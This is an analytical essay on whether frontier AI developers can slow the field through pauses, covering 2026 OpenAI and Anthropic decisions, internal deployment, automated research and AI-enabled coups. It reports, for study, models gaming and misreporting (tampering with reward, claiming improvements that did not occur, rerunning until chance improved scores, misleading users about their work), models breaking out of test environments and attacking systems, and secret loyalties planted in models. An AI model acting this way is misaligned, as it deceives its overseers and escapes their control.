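Altman's description makes this case weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice. Customers don't want an agent that misleads them about its work, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same choice. OpenAI also hoped to use the same base model for more reinforcement learning, so it kept much of what it had paid for. An OpenAI spokesperson said on the day of the announcement that more models were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety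 standards*.

OpenAI's customers got the next Astra model on 17 November instead of in October, a delay of two and a half to seven weeks. Nobody outside the company knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so it's impossible to say whether releasing it would have advanced the public frontier.

### Whether rivals slowed down in return

The day after the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back. He thought it had a clear lead with its model Claude Opus 5.5 and could wait until about the end of the year to release anything stronger, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else could plausibly catch up. For antitrust reasons, he wanted Anthropic to do this without announcing or promising anything.

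Anthropic released Fable 5.2 six weeks later, before OpenAI's upgrade. It could have cited the second exception, because Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index by then. The episode is a small example of how a third company can undo an understanding between two others. Google had promised nothing, and its progress gave Anthropic a reason to continue, whether or not Anthropic ever considered waiting.

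Also in November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. The delay was longer than either of the training pauses OpenAI announced, but it applied to only one future run, and other work continued. OpenAI's example may have made the delay easier to justify, since Anthropic knew its closest rival had recently accepted delays too, but there's no direct evidence for this.

By early December, no frontier developer had publicly stopped training because a rival had done so. Those that stopped did so after accidents of their own, and they started again when they judged their safeguards good enough. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge.

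Several people who welcomed the pauses wanted more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, was more positive about the August pause. According to Axios, she argued that pacing means taking as long as you need to meet a reasonable standard of safety, and that the pause could guide later cases. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify that a model is safe. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left, and Freedman thought the company would have lost more researchers if it hadn't paused.

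### How a company can lead by example

A company that can't slow its rivals may still change how they work. In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", a developer benefits from adopting a responsible practice, and rivals copy it because they want the same benefit. The main example is recruits telling rivals why they chose Anthropic, but Amodei says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. Other developers can also adopt safety techniques that a company publishes, and published risk analyses help the public supervise the whole industry.

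Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He thinks people underestimate the effect because nobody has to agree to anything. He says it works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also admits that staying ahead has the drawback of speeding up the field.

When a practice spreads, it helps to know how much rivals had to give up to adopt it and whether they had separate reasons to do so before crediting the race to the top. Rivals will copy a practice that requires little sacrifice under very little pressure.

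#### Published safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first published safety framework from a frontier developer. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund write that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the frameworks share, including conditions for halting deployment or development.

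The timing suggests that governments had a lot to do with the spread of safety frameworks. After Anthropic published its framework, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and several did so just before it. The British government had also asked leading developers for their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. Some kind of framework would probably have spread without Anthropic, but Anthropic's gave the others a model to copy and made it hard for them to argue that no company could write one.

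Frameworks were also easy to adopt. Publishing one takes some staff time, and a promise to halt doesn't constrain a company until a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic weakened its own promise when keeping it looked likely to become burdensome. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now use this as an excuse to weaken theirs without offering more transparency in return. Exceptions can also spread from one company to another, as promises can. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own exception, and may have copied the idea or arrived at it independently.

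The effect on the law has been more durable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act, and the company keeps its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company can't repeal a statute the way it can weaken its own voluntary framework. Legislators could also write rules more easily once they had examples of what developers were able to do. Through the law, one company's decision probably influenced its rivals, including any that cared little about recruits' opinions. It changed what they must document and disclose, but it affected how fast they advance only indirectly, if at all.

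#### Outside evaluators

By November 2026, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, whom it had promised access similar to an employee's. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

This practice is riskier for a company than publishing a policy. Evaluators inside the company can see secrets that would help its competitors, and they may report things its managers would prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment limited the risk of exposing secrets.

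It's harder to show that Anthropic's example caused the wider interest. OpenAI had already brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate the Hugging Face attack when Anthropic announced in August that it would ask METR to review Anthropic's own incidents. In June, Anthropic (2026) had asked governments to require every frontier developer to engage external evaluators, which suggests that it didn't expect leading by example to be enough. A recommendation from the White House also doesn't mean that rivals have adopted the practice, and two months is too short to tell how many will give evaluators real access.

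#### Shared suppliers and published research

Practices can also spread through the firms that several developers hire. After its incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to cut off internet access by default, try to break out of the test environment themselves before using it, state in every prompt what the model may and may not do, and watch the model as it works. ITPro names one testing firm, Irregular, as the source of faulty set-ups behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm that improves its set-up for one of these customers has good reason to use it for the others, whether or not the change impresses recruits or journalists.

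Publishing safety research is another example. To find out what bad training tasks do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't behave nearly as badly.

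Anthropic used details of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had shared in designing the simulations. The result gives any developer a reason to check its own training tasks. Such checks should also make models better at their work, and rivals are most likely to copy safety practices that do so. The test of Amodei's theory is whether they also copy practices that slow them down, and so far there's little evidence that they do.

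### The cases compared

| Case | What the company held back | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | 9 months | Outsiders published a copy after 6 months |
| Early Claude, 2022 | Release | From summer 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Release | 7 months | Took about another year to match it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General access | From April | OpenAI sold a comparable model by September |
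| Anthropic's training freeze, April 2026 | Changes to training tasks | About a month | Didn't know about it |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks; largest run longer | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of top models | 11 days | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | Successor on 17 November | The same |

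These few cases allow only limited conclusions. All of them come from two companies, and most from a single year. It's also impossible to observe what would have happened in 2026 if OpenAI had kept training through September and everything else had stayed the same. Rivals' launch dates are known, but not when they would have launched their models otherwise.

The companies also chose when to stop, usually after an accident, when customers, staff and officials were all asking for caution and carrying on would have hurt their reputations unusually badly. A pause without an accident to justify it might go very differently. When several companies have accidents at once, as in August, it is even harder to tell whether they copied each other in pausing or stopped independently.

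Some cases must be missing from the table. Anthropic did not disclose its spring freeze until months later. Other developers may have slowed down without saying so, or considered a pause and decided against it.

The pauses in training were also short and partial. No frontier developer has stopped all its capability work for months, so these cases can't show how fast followers advance once the company they were copying has been paused for a long time.

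## The case that control of a leading company still decides

People who think it matters who controls a leading AI company can accept that no company's restraint has yet held the frontier back for long. They care about the many other decisions such a company makes while it keeps working, often before rivals or governments know about them.

### Choosing what to build next

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without this ability have improved by only 6. No pause so far has changed the pace nearly as much as this difference, which comes to 16 points over two years, or more than two and a half years of progress at the slower rate.

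OpenAI's decision can't explain the whole difference. Developers moved staff and compute to reasoning models once they saw that these worked, so ordinary models probably improved more slowly than they would have otherwise. Rivals were also close behind, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's. If somebody else would have found the method within a year, OpenAI brought its benefits forward by a year at most.

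Still, the episode suggests that a leader can speed up the field more easily than slow it down. Rivals copy a method that works, but if the leader decides not to look for one, they have no reason to do the same.

The fewer companies are looking for the next important method, the more one company's absence would delay its discovery. Suppose each company would take a year on average to find the method, with an equal chance of finding it in any month. Two companies searching independently would find it in six months on average, and five would find it in 2.4 months. If one company stopped searching, the average delay would be six months if there had been two companies, but only about 18 days if there had been five.

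It therefore matters a lot whether Alberto is right that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. Alberto's best evidence is the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But even two dominant companies don't search independently. They read the same papers, hire from the same pool and try many of the same ideas, so losing one of them would delay progress by less than six months in this example.

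Being first with an idea doesn't give a company control over it, either. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it and reached the public first.

### Models that only their developer can use

A company deploys a model internally when its own staff use it for real work, whether or not customers ever get it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will always be deployed this way first. It found almost no governance aimed at this stage.

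Companies have usually tested their models for danger shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main risk is to the people who buy the product. An AI model can do harm before anyone buys it if a thief steals it, an employee misuses it, or it breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

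Models used inside a company may also have fewer restrictions than the ones it sells. Kwon and Casper (2026) write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. They may also let models change the company's code or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of public products because a company that uses its best model for research is already shaping what it will release next, and when.

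The law partly covers companies' internal use of AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention internal use and call for quarterly summaries of it. But neither act defines "extensively", one of the words that determine when its duties apply, and neither gives regulators an independent way to check what a company tells them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts those it builds and uses only for scientific research.

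The obvious objection is that outsiders can see more than they could a year ago. METR studied the AI agents that developers were using internally in early 2026 and found them doing significant engineering work. It thought regular checks of a whole company were much more promising than checks of each model at release. Altman has since promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, as Amodei did at Anthropic.

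Outside evaluators can embarrass a company, and their reports may lead a government to act. But they can't stop a training run, and the company decides how much they see. A company can also slow its rivals by never offering a model to customers, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Meanwhile, the company can use that model to speed up its own research.

### Whether automated research would widen a lead

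In recursive self-improvement, each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one. Part of this loop is already running. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had already run the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt.

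*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay, predicted that the leading developers' effective workforces would grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents, and that this would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". Its predictions about the results were much less certain. Automation might only speed up the familiar kind of progress, or it might change the nature of AI and of the competition to build it.

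Whether the loop would keep widening the leader's lead depends on the follower, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two companies each gain one point of capability a month until they reach level 10. At that level their models can do most of the research, and the leader's speed rises to five points a month. The leader reaches level 10 today, when the follower is at level 7, three months behind.

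| Month | Leader's level | Follower that also speeds up to 5 a month | Follower that speeds up to 2.5 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Lead at month 9 | | 3 months | 12 months |

When the follower speeds up as much as the leader, the gap grows from 3 points to 15, which is as much progress as 15 months used to bring. But the follower can now cover those 15 points in three months, so the lead is as long as before. If the leader's board paused development, it would still delay the frontier by no more than three months.

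By month 9, the slower follower needs 12 months to catch up, and that figure keeps rising. In that case, one company's board could set the pace for at least a year. A follower might fall this far behind because it has fewer chips or because the leader keeps its best models to itself. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use broadly similar amounts of compute, so the case of the faster follower seems to fit the race between them better, while the slower follower's case better fits Chinese developers.

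#### How much the agents speed up research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks the agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

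OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. The researchers evidently value the agents highly, but their answers don't measure how much faster research as a whole is going.

The work that agents can't do limits how much they can speed up research. If agents did half the work ten times as fast and people did the other half at the old speed, research would take 55% as long, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would only double the speed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that compute could also become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

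Developers disagree about how much of the remaining work is judgement. OpenAI found in September that its agents rarely did high-level planning, and said people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. But The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June that people made less than 10% of decisions about direction. The two companies may well be counting different kinds of decision, since choosing what to try after a failed experiment is much easier than choosing a research programme.

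#### Two tests of AI researchers

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI designed to find out whether models can invent new training methods. Epoch based the test on a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and asked them to come up with a method that improved on a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

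GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. On a more generous reading it achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model reported an improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated how new their methods were. A company that relied on them would have to check everything they reported.

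Newer models, whose training data probably included SDPO, did better but still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

An earlier study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and compute. The papers' human authors reviewed and rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the agents' papers and might have preferred their own approach, but the agents' automated reviews had raised many of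 the same problems.

These results are evidence against any company having fully automated its research by the autumn of 2026. They are weaker evidence against a widening lead, because a company can gain from agents that only do its engineering. Both results are compatible with METR's October estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Both tests were also small, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

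Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, expects advanced AI to arrive later than most people at the leading developers do. In 2025 Erdil told Patel that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, was about three decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel hosted in November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

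If Erdil's median is right, rivals will have more than a decade to overtake one another, and control of any one company today will probably matter less. But a one-in-five chance within about two years is high enough for a board to plan for, and Erdil is one of the more sceptical forecasters.

### Rules that reach more than a billion people

A leading company also decides how its own models behave, and it doesn't need to be ahead of its rivals to do that. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Its public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, including when they should refuse a request and how honest they should be. If a change to those rules altered the advice given to one user in a thousand, it would affect 1.2 million people a week.

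Rivals cannot undo a company's decision about how its model answers users just by carrying on with their own work. If a company makes its model more candid about medical uncertainty, it changes what its users read, even if every other developer does the opposite. This kind of influence depends more on how many users the company has than on how many months ahead it is.

Competition limits the rules a company can impose on users, because those who dislike them can switch to another model. But users will notice an irritating refusal much sooner than a slight bias in political answers. Models also don't always follow their developers' rules, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Rules of this kind are a good reason to care who runs OpenAI, but they have little direct effect on the pace of AI and don't show that its board could slow anyone else down.

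### Power without a public mandate

If control of one company decides so much, a few people have great power that no voter gave them. During OpenAI's crisis, Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) argued that a "tiny cadre of technology leaders", together with rich companies and investors, controlled the technology while public oversight lagged behind. OpenAI now writes that AGI "must be democratically governed", but its directors answer to a foundation whose board has mostly the same members. At SpaceX, one man holds about 85% of the votes.

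*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines the worst outcome, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the chance that they will refuse protects democracies. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that protection by doing their work.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models. Military robots running those models, for example, could pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons design, gaining power until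 nobody could resist them.

The company is most vulnerable from the inside. Someone who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in a model would do it during training, which few outsiders can observe, and could then use the finished model to help hide the loyalty in the next one. Apollo Research's report raises a similar concern, that a company could use internal deployment to gain enormous power undetected.

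To reduce the danger, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to make and enforce rules against such misuse, to have their models audited for secret loyalties, and to share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures work only if several people or organisations can check one another, which a founder with unchallenged control might not allow.

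All of this requires AI well beyond what developers had in 2026. A coup would also be much harder while rivals had models nearly as good, since they could help expose or defend against it. When Anthropic and OpenAI are about a week apart, neither has exclusive access to much.

That protection would weaken under the same conditions that let one company set the pace. A company with a year's lead and its best models hidden could stop for safety's sake without being overtaken, but it would also be in the best position to abuse its power. Anyone who welcomes that much control because the current board is careful has to consider who might hold it later, since boards can change quickly, as OpenAI's did when it lost most of its members in five days.

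### One project instead of several

Some people want to put a single organisation in charge by merging the frontier developers of the United States and its allies into one project. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other American developers all joined, the closest developer outside it would be Chinese. The project's board could then pause for roughly seven to nine months before anyone caught up, compared with about a week for Anthropic alone in November 2026.

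*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is a rough but careful analysis by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forethought thinks merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside the project could still compete and governments could restrain separate companies through regulation. A merger would also end any competition between developers to look safer than their rivals.

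Merging the developers could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Combining five developers would pool about three and a half times the compute that OpenAI alone used in December 2025, which might lengthen the American lead and allow a longer pause later. But the merged project might be slow and bureaucratic, and it might have fewer new ideas because it had fewer independent teams. China could respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to hold the Americans back, for example with a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically impossible even with a long lead.

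It is just as uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target, so hostile states might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project might also be easier to get into than several smaller ones, because it would have more staff and buildings.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No Western rival would be left with the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would probably also work closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Its founders could build in checks and balances, or let other companies sell access to its models. But these would be policies that a powerful enough project could drop, whereas separate companies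 have to sell good products to survive, whatever their policies.

Forethought's best guess was that a merger is "probably net bad", mainly because of this concentration of power, but it stressed that it was very uncertain. Its conclusion depends partly on how well governments could control several companies at once. Governments had made little progress on that by late 2026, which makes the alternative to a merger look worse than Forethought hoped. Having several projects also raises the chance that one of them builds a system nobody can control, so a reader who thinks that danger is high and a coup unlikely could reasonably prefer a single project.

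A later collection, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), explores a version in which governments develop AGI together. A board appointed by several countries would have a better claim to a public mandate than a company's founders, and no single government could direct it. But each member would have to trust the others not to run a second project in secret, and a powerful country left outside would have a strong reason to start its own.

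## Stopping alone, conditionally or by agreement

Companies could slow down together without merging if they made an agreement or governments passed a law that binds them all. Until then, a company that fears what it is building has to decide whether to stop alone. In November 2026, people who mostly agreed about the danger argued publicly over whether such a company should stop.

Anthropic had already argued against stopping alone in a June essay, *When AI Builds Itself*. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation it thought was missing, according to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI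 development*, called this "cost-free" rhetoric, well timed for the company's share sale. The offer did require little of Anthropic in June, because it depended on several well-funded developers in more than one country stopping on the same terms and checking on each other, and they had no system for doing that.

### Saving the lead for later

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defended careful companies that keep developing AI. He uses SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for the view that worried companies, employees and countries must stop regardless of what others do, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

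Alexander prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. If nobody can achieve one, his fallback is Plan C, in which the companies that take the danger seriously stay ahead until their AI is on the brink of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They then pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasts, and "burn the lead" by spending all of that time on alignment research. Just before the careless company catches up, they release a superintelligence that they hope is safe.

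A company that stops today probably won't have a lead to use up when the most dangerous systems arrive. Staff who resign in protest would also weaken the alignment teams that Plan C relies on. Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but objects to giving up the fallback for a tiny increase in the chance of one.

Plan C requires a company to stop when its technology is most valuable. Investors, staff and the military would have more reason to resist a pause then than they do now. Anthropic promises in its safety policy to delay if it has a clear lead, but nobody has seen it keep that promise under such pressure.

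### A pause that can end

Three days later, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had argued against an unusually weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a frontier developer announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If nobody follows, it resumes training.

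A company that pauses alone can define the pause around its own teams and projects. It doesn't have to negotiate a definition that suits everyone before it starts, and it can change the terms later if others join.

Anthropic tried part of this at the end of November, when it postponed pretraining its next flagship model until January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to areas such as safety and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

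So a company can move staff in this way and keep functioning. But Anthropic didn't stop all its frontier work, and its decision to resume depended on its own progress, not on what rivals did. We therefore can't infer from its delay whether rivals would join the kind of pause Irving has in mind.

A company that agrees to a conditional pause has to stop only if its rivals do too. Irving doesn't think this makes the pause easier to get, because the company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which it wouldn't need if it stopped alone. Suppose OpenAI cancels its largest training run but continues hundreds of small experiments, and Google promises to stop once its current run ends. Anthropic's managers could reasonably disagree about whether their condition has been met, and those who want to continue will always be able to find a reason to doubt it.

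### Whether to trust the careful companies

Mowshowitz starts from a simpler rule, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He doesn't accept "someone else will build it anyway" as one. He agrees with Alexander that a fallback is valuable because a global pause may never happen. But he thinks reasonable pressure on companies to stop might improve even the fallback's chances, and that employees who quit and explain why have clearly helped to raise the alarm.

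Alexander also expects the companies to execute Plan C badly, judging by how they work now, even if the technical approach is sound. In an exchange he reproduces, he gives at least a 90% chance of success to a really good version of the plan, which is better than what he expects to see. He had started from a 25% overall chance of catastrophe and reasoned that an unusually well-run plan would cut it by a little more than half. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

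Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to a small group racing for power because it believes it is the good side, and he prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Any developer can consider itself the careful one, and Felstead points out that if they all do, each concludes that it should keep going.

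Alexander could answer that someone will lead the race anyway, and that the world is safer if the leader is a company that takes alignment seriously. Buterin's objection doesn't refute that, but it does show why rivals would find Plan C threatening, since a company following it would be trying hardest to get ahead just when it most needed their trust.

### When a lead is worth saving

The two sides disagree about how long the lead is, how likely others are to follow, and how much more useful safety research becomes close to superintelligence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how these premises interact.

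Suppose a company is L weeks ahead. It can stop now and spend those weeks on safety research with today's models, or it can save them until its models are much more advanced, when each week of research will be worth v times as much. If it stops now, there is also a chance q that the others join in, which gives everyone T more weeks. Stopping now is worth L + qT, and saving the lead is worth vL. Stopping now is therefore better if

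q > (v − 1) × L / T

With a joint pause of 52 weeks, the chance that others follow has to be higher than this:

| Situation | Later research worth twice as much | Later research worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 1 week | 2% | 17% |
| Lead of 26 weeks | 50% | Stopping now is never better |
| Lead of 26 weeks, pause ends after 4 weeks if nobody follows | 8% | 69% |

The last row is Irving's version. The company stands to lose only four weeks of its lead, so it can accept a much higher risk that its rivals won't stop too, as long as four weeks is enough for them to decide.

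On public evidence, Anthropic was about a week ahead of OpenAI in November, so it had very little lead to save. Alexander could reply that Plan C concerns the lead at the critical moment, which might be longer if automated research lets the leader pull away. He could also count OpenAI as a careful company and measure the two companies' joint lead over everyone else. But if OpenAI is careful, most of that lead remains when Anthropic stops.

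The calculation leaves out what a company loses by falling behind. A company that is no longer among the leaders might have less influence over a later agreement and attract fewer recruits and customers.

#### The chance that others follow

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI developers to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed its letter but no developer paused. No leading company had offered to go first, however. By early December, no rival had publicly joined any of the pauses of 2026. But OpenAI paused after its own accidents, and Anthropic postponed its pretraining to improve its own safeguards, so a pause meant to persuade others to join might have more effect. The chance that rivals would join is probably low, but even a low chance may be enough to justify a pause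 by a company that is a week ahead.

#### The value of safety research now

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, a company can make good use of extra time before its models are near superintelligence.

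More advanced models could still make each week far more productive, since they could do much of the alignment research themselves. But researchers would then depend on systems whose alignment they hadn't yet established. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that such systems would miss something essential and that there would be no second try, and Mowshowitz considers that fear reasonable.

How much time the work needs also matters. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland says that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. If so, no company has a lead long enough to help much, whether it uses that lead now or later.

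### Why a small field might manage it together

An agreement is easier to reach and keep when only a few companies are at the frontier, even though each is too close to its rivals to set the pace alone. Four companies have six pairwise relationships to manage, while twenty have 190. If each company had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, all four would do so about 66% of the time, but all twenty only about 12%. With fewer companies, outside inspectors would also have fewer places to visit, and campaigners would have fewer boards to persuade.

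A joint slowdown would also need all four companies, because an agreement among three would leave the fourth free to advance the frontier. A single founder could therefore prevent it by refusing to sign.

Even with only a few companies to check, it would be hard to verify that they had stopped. Jungpil Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, quotes Anthropic's warning that the "incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead. Anthropic also acknowledged that AI training is much easier to hide than missile silos. A run of 10^26 operations might occupy SpaceX's Colossus 2 for only four days. Satellite photographs wouldn't show whether a busy data centre was training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would need to be inside the company.

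Hahn, who teaches at the National University of Singapore, also objects that Anthropic described a pause without saying what would end it. Ending one would require a specific goal for alignment research and someone to judge whether it had been met. Without both, companies that had agreed to stop could still disagree about when to restart, and the least patient company would probably determine when they all did.

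### From an employees' letter to a proposed law

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, they asked the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, including technology and rules. They didn't demand that their own employers stop immediately.

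The Free Beacon's article opposes pausing and doubts that treaties work. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and four more countries have acquired the bomb in the more than half a century since. The article credits American military protection more than the treaty for keeping the number low. That is a good argument against relying on a treaty alone, though nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than any AI capability so far.

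#### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay took up the employees' phrase and set out three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
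2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone, and Amodei compared it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The second step is the one that would slow the frontier. Holland & Knight explains that it could involve checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to meet particular alignment standards before its developer went further. Companies might also limit training compute, the kind of training runs they do, or how far they let AI improve AI.

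American companies may be able to do this without waiting for China. ChinaTalk estimates that limits of this kind would use up part of the American lead but probably not all. Chinese developers would have fewer new models to follow. And because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, giving up a large share of compute slows progress less than one might expect. This would help if a year or two of slower progress is enough, as Amodei hopes, but it wouldn't provide the many years that Lifland wants.

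Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This applies Irving's idea to the United States, which has a far larger lead to give up than Anthropic does.

#### The five legislative principles

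By 30 November Amodei was asking for a law based on five principles: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits so that recursive self-improvement never became complete, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Developers would have to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally or selling it, according to UA.News. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block a release it considered too dangerous.

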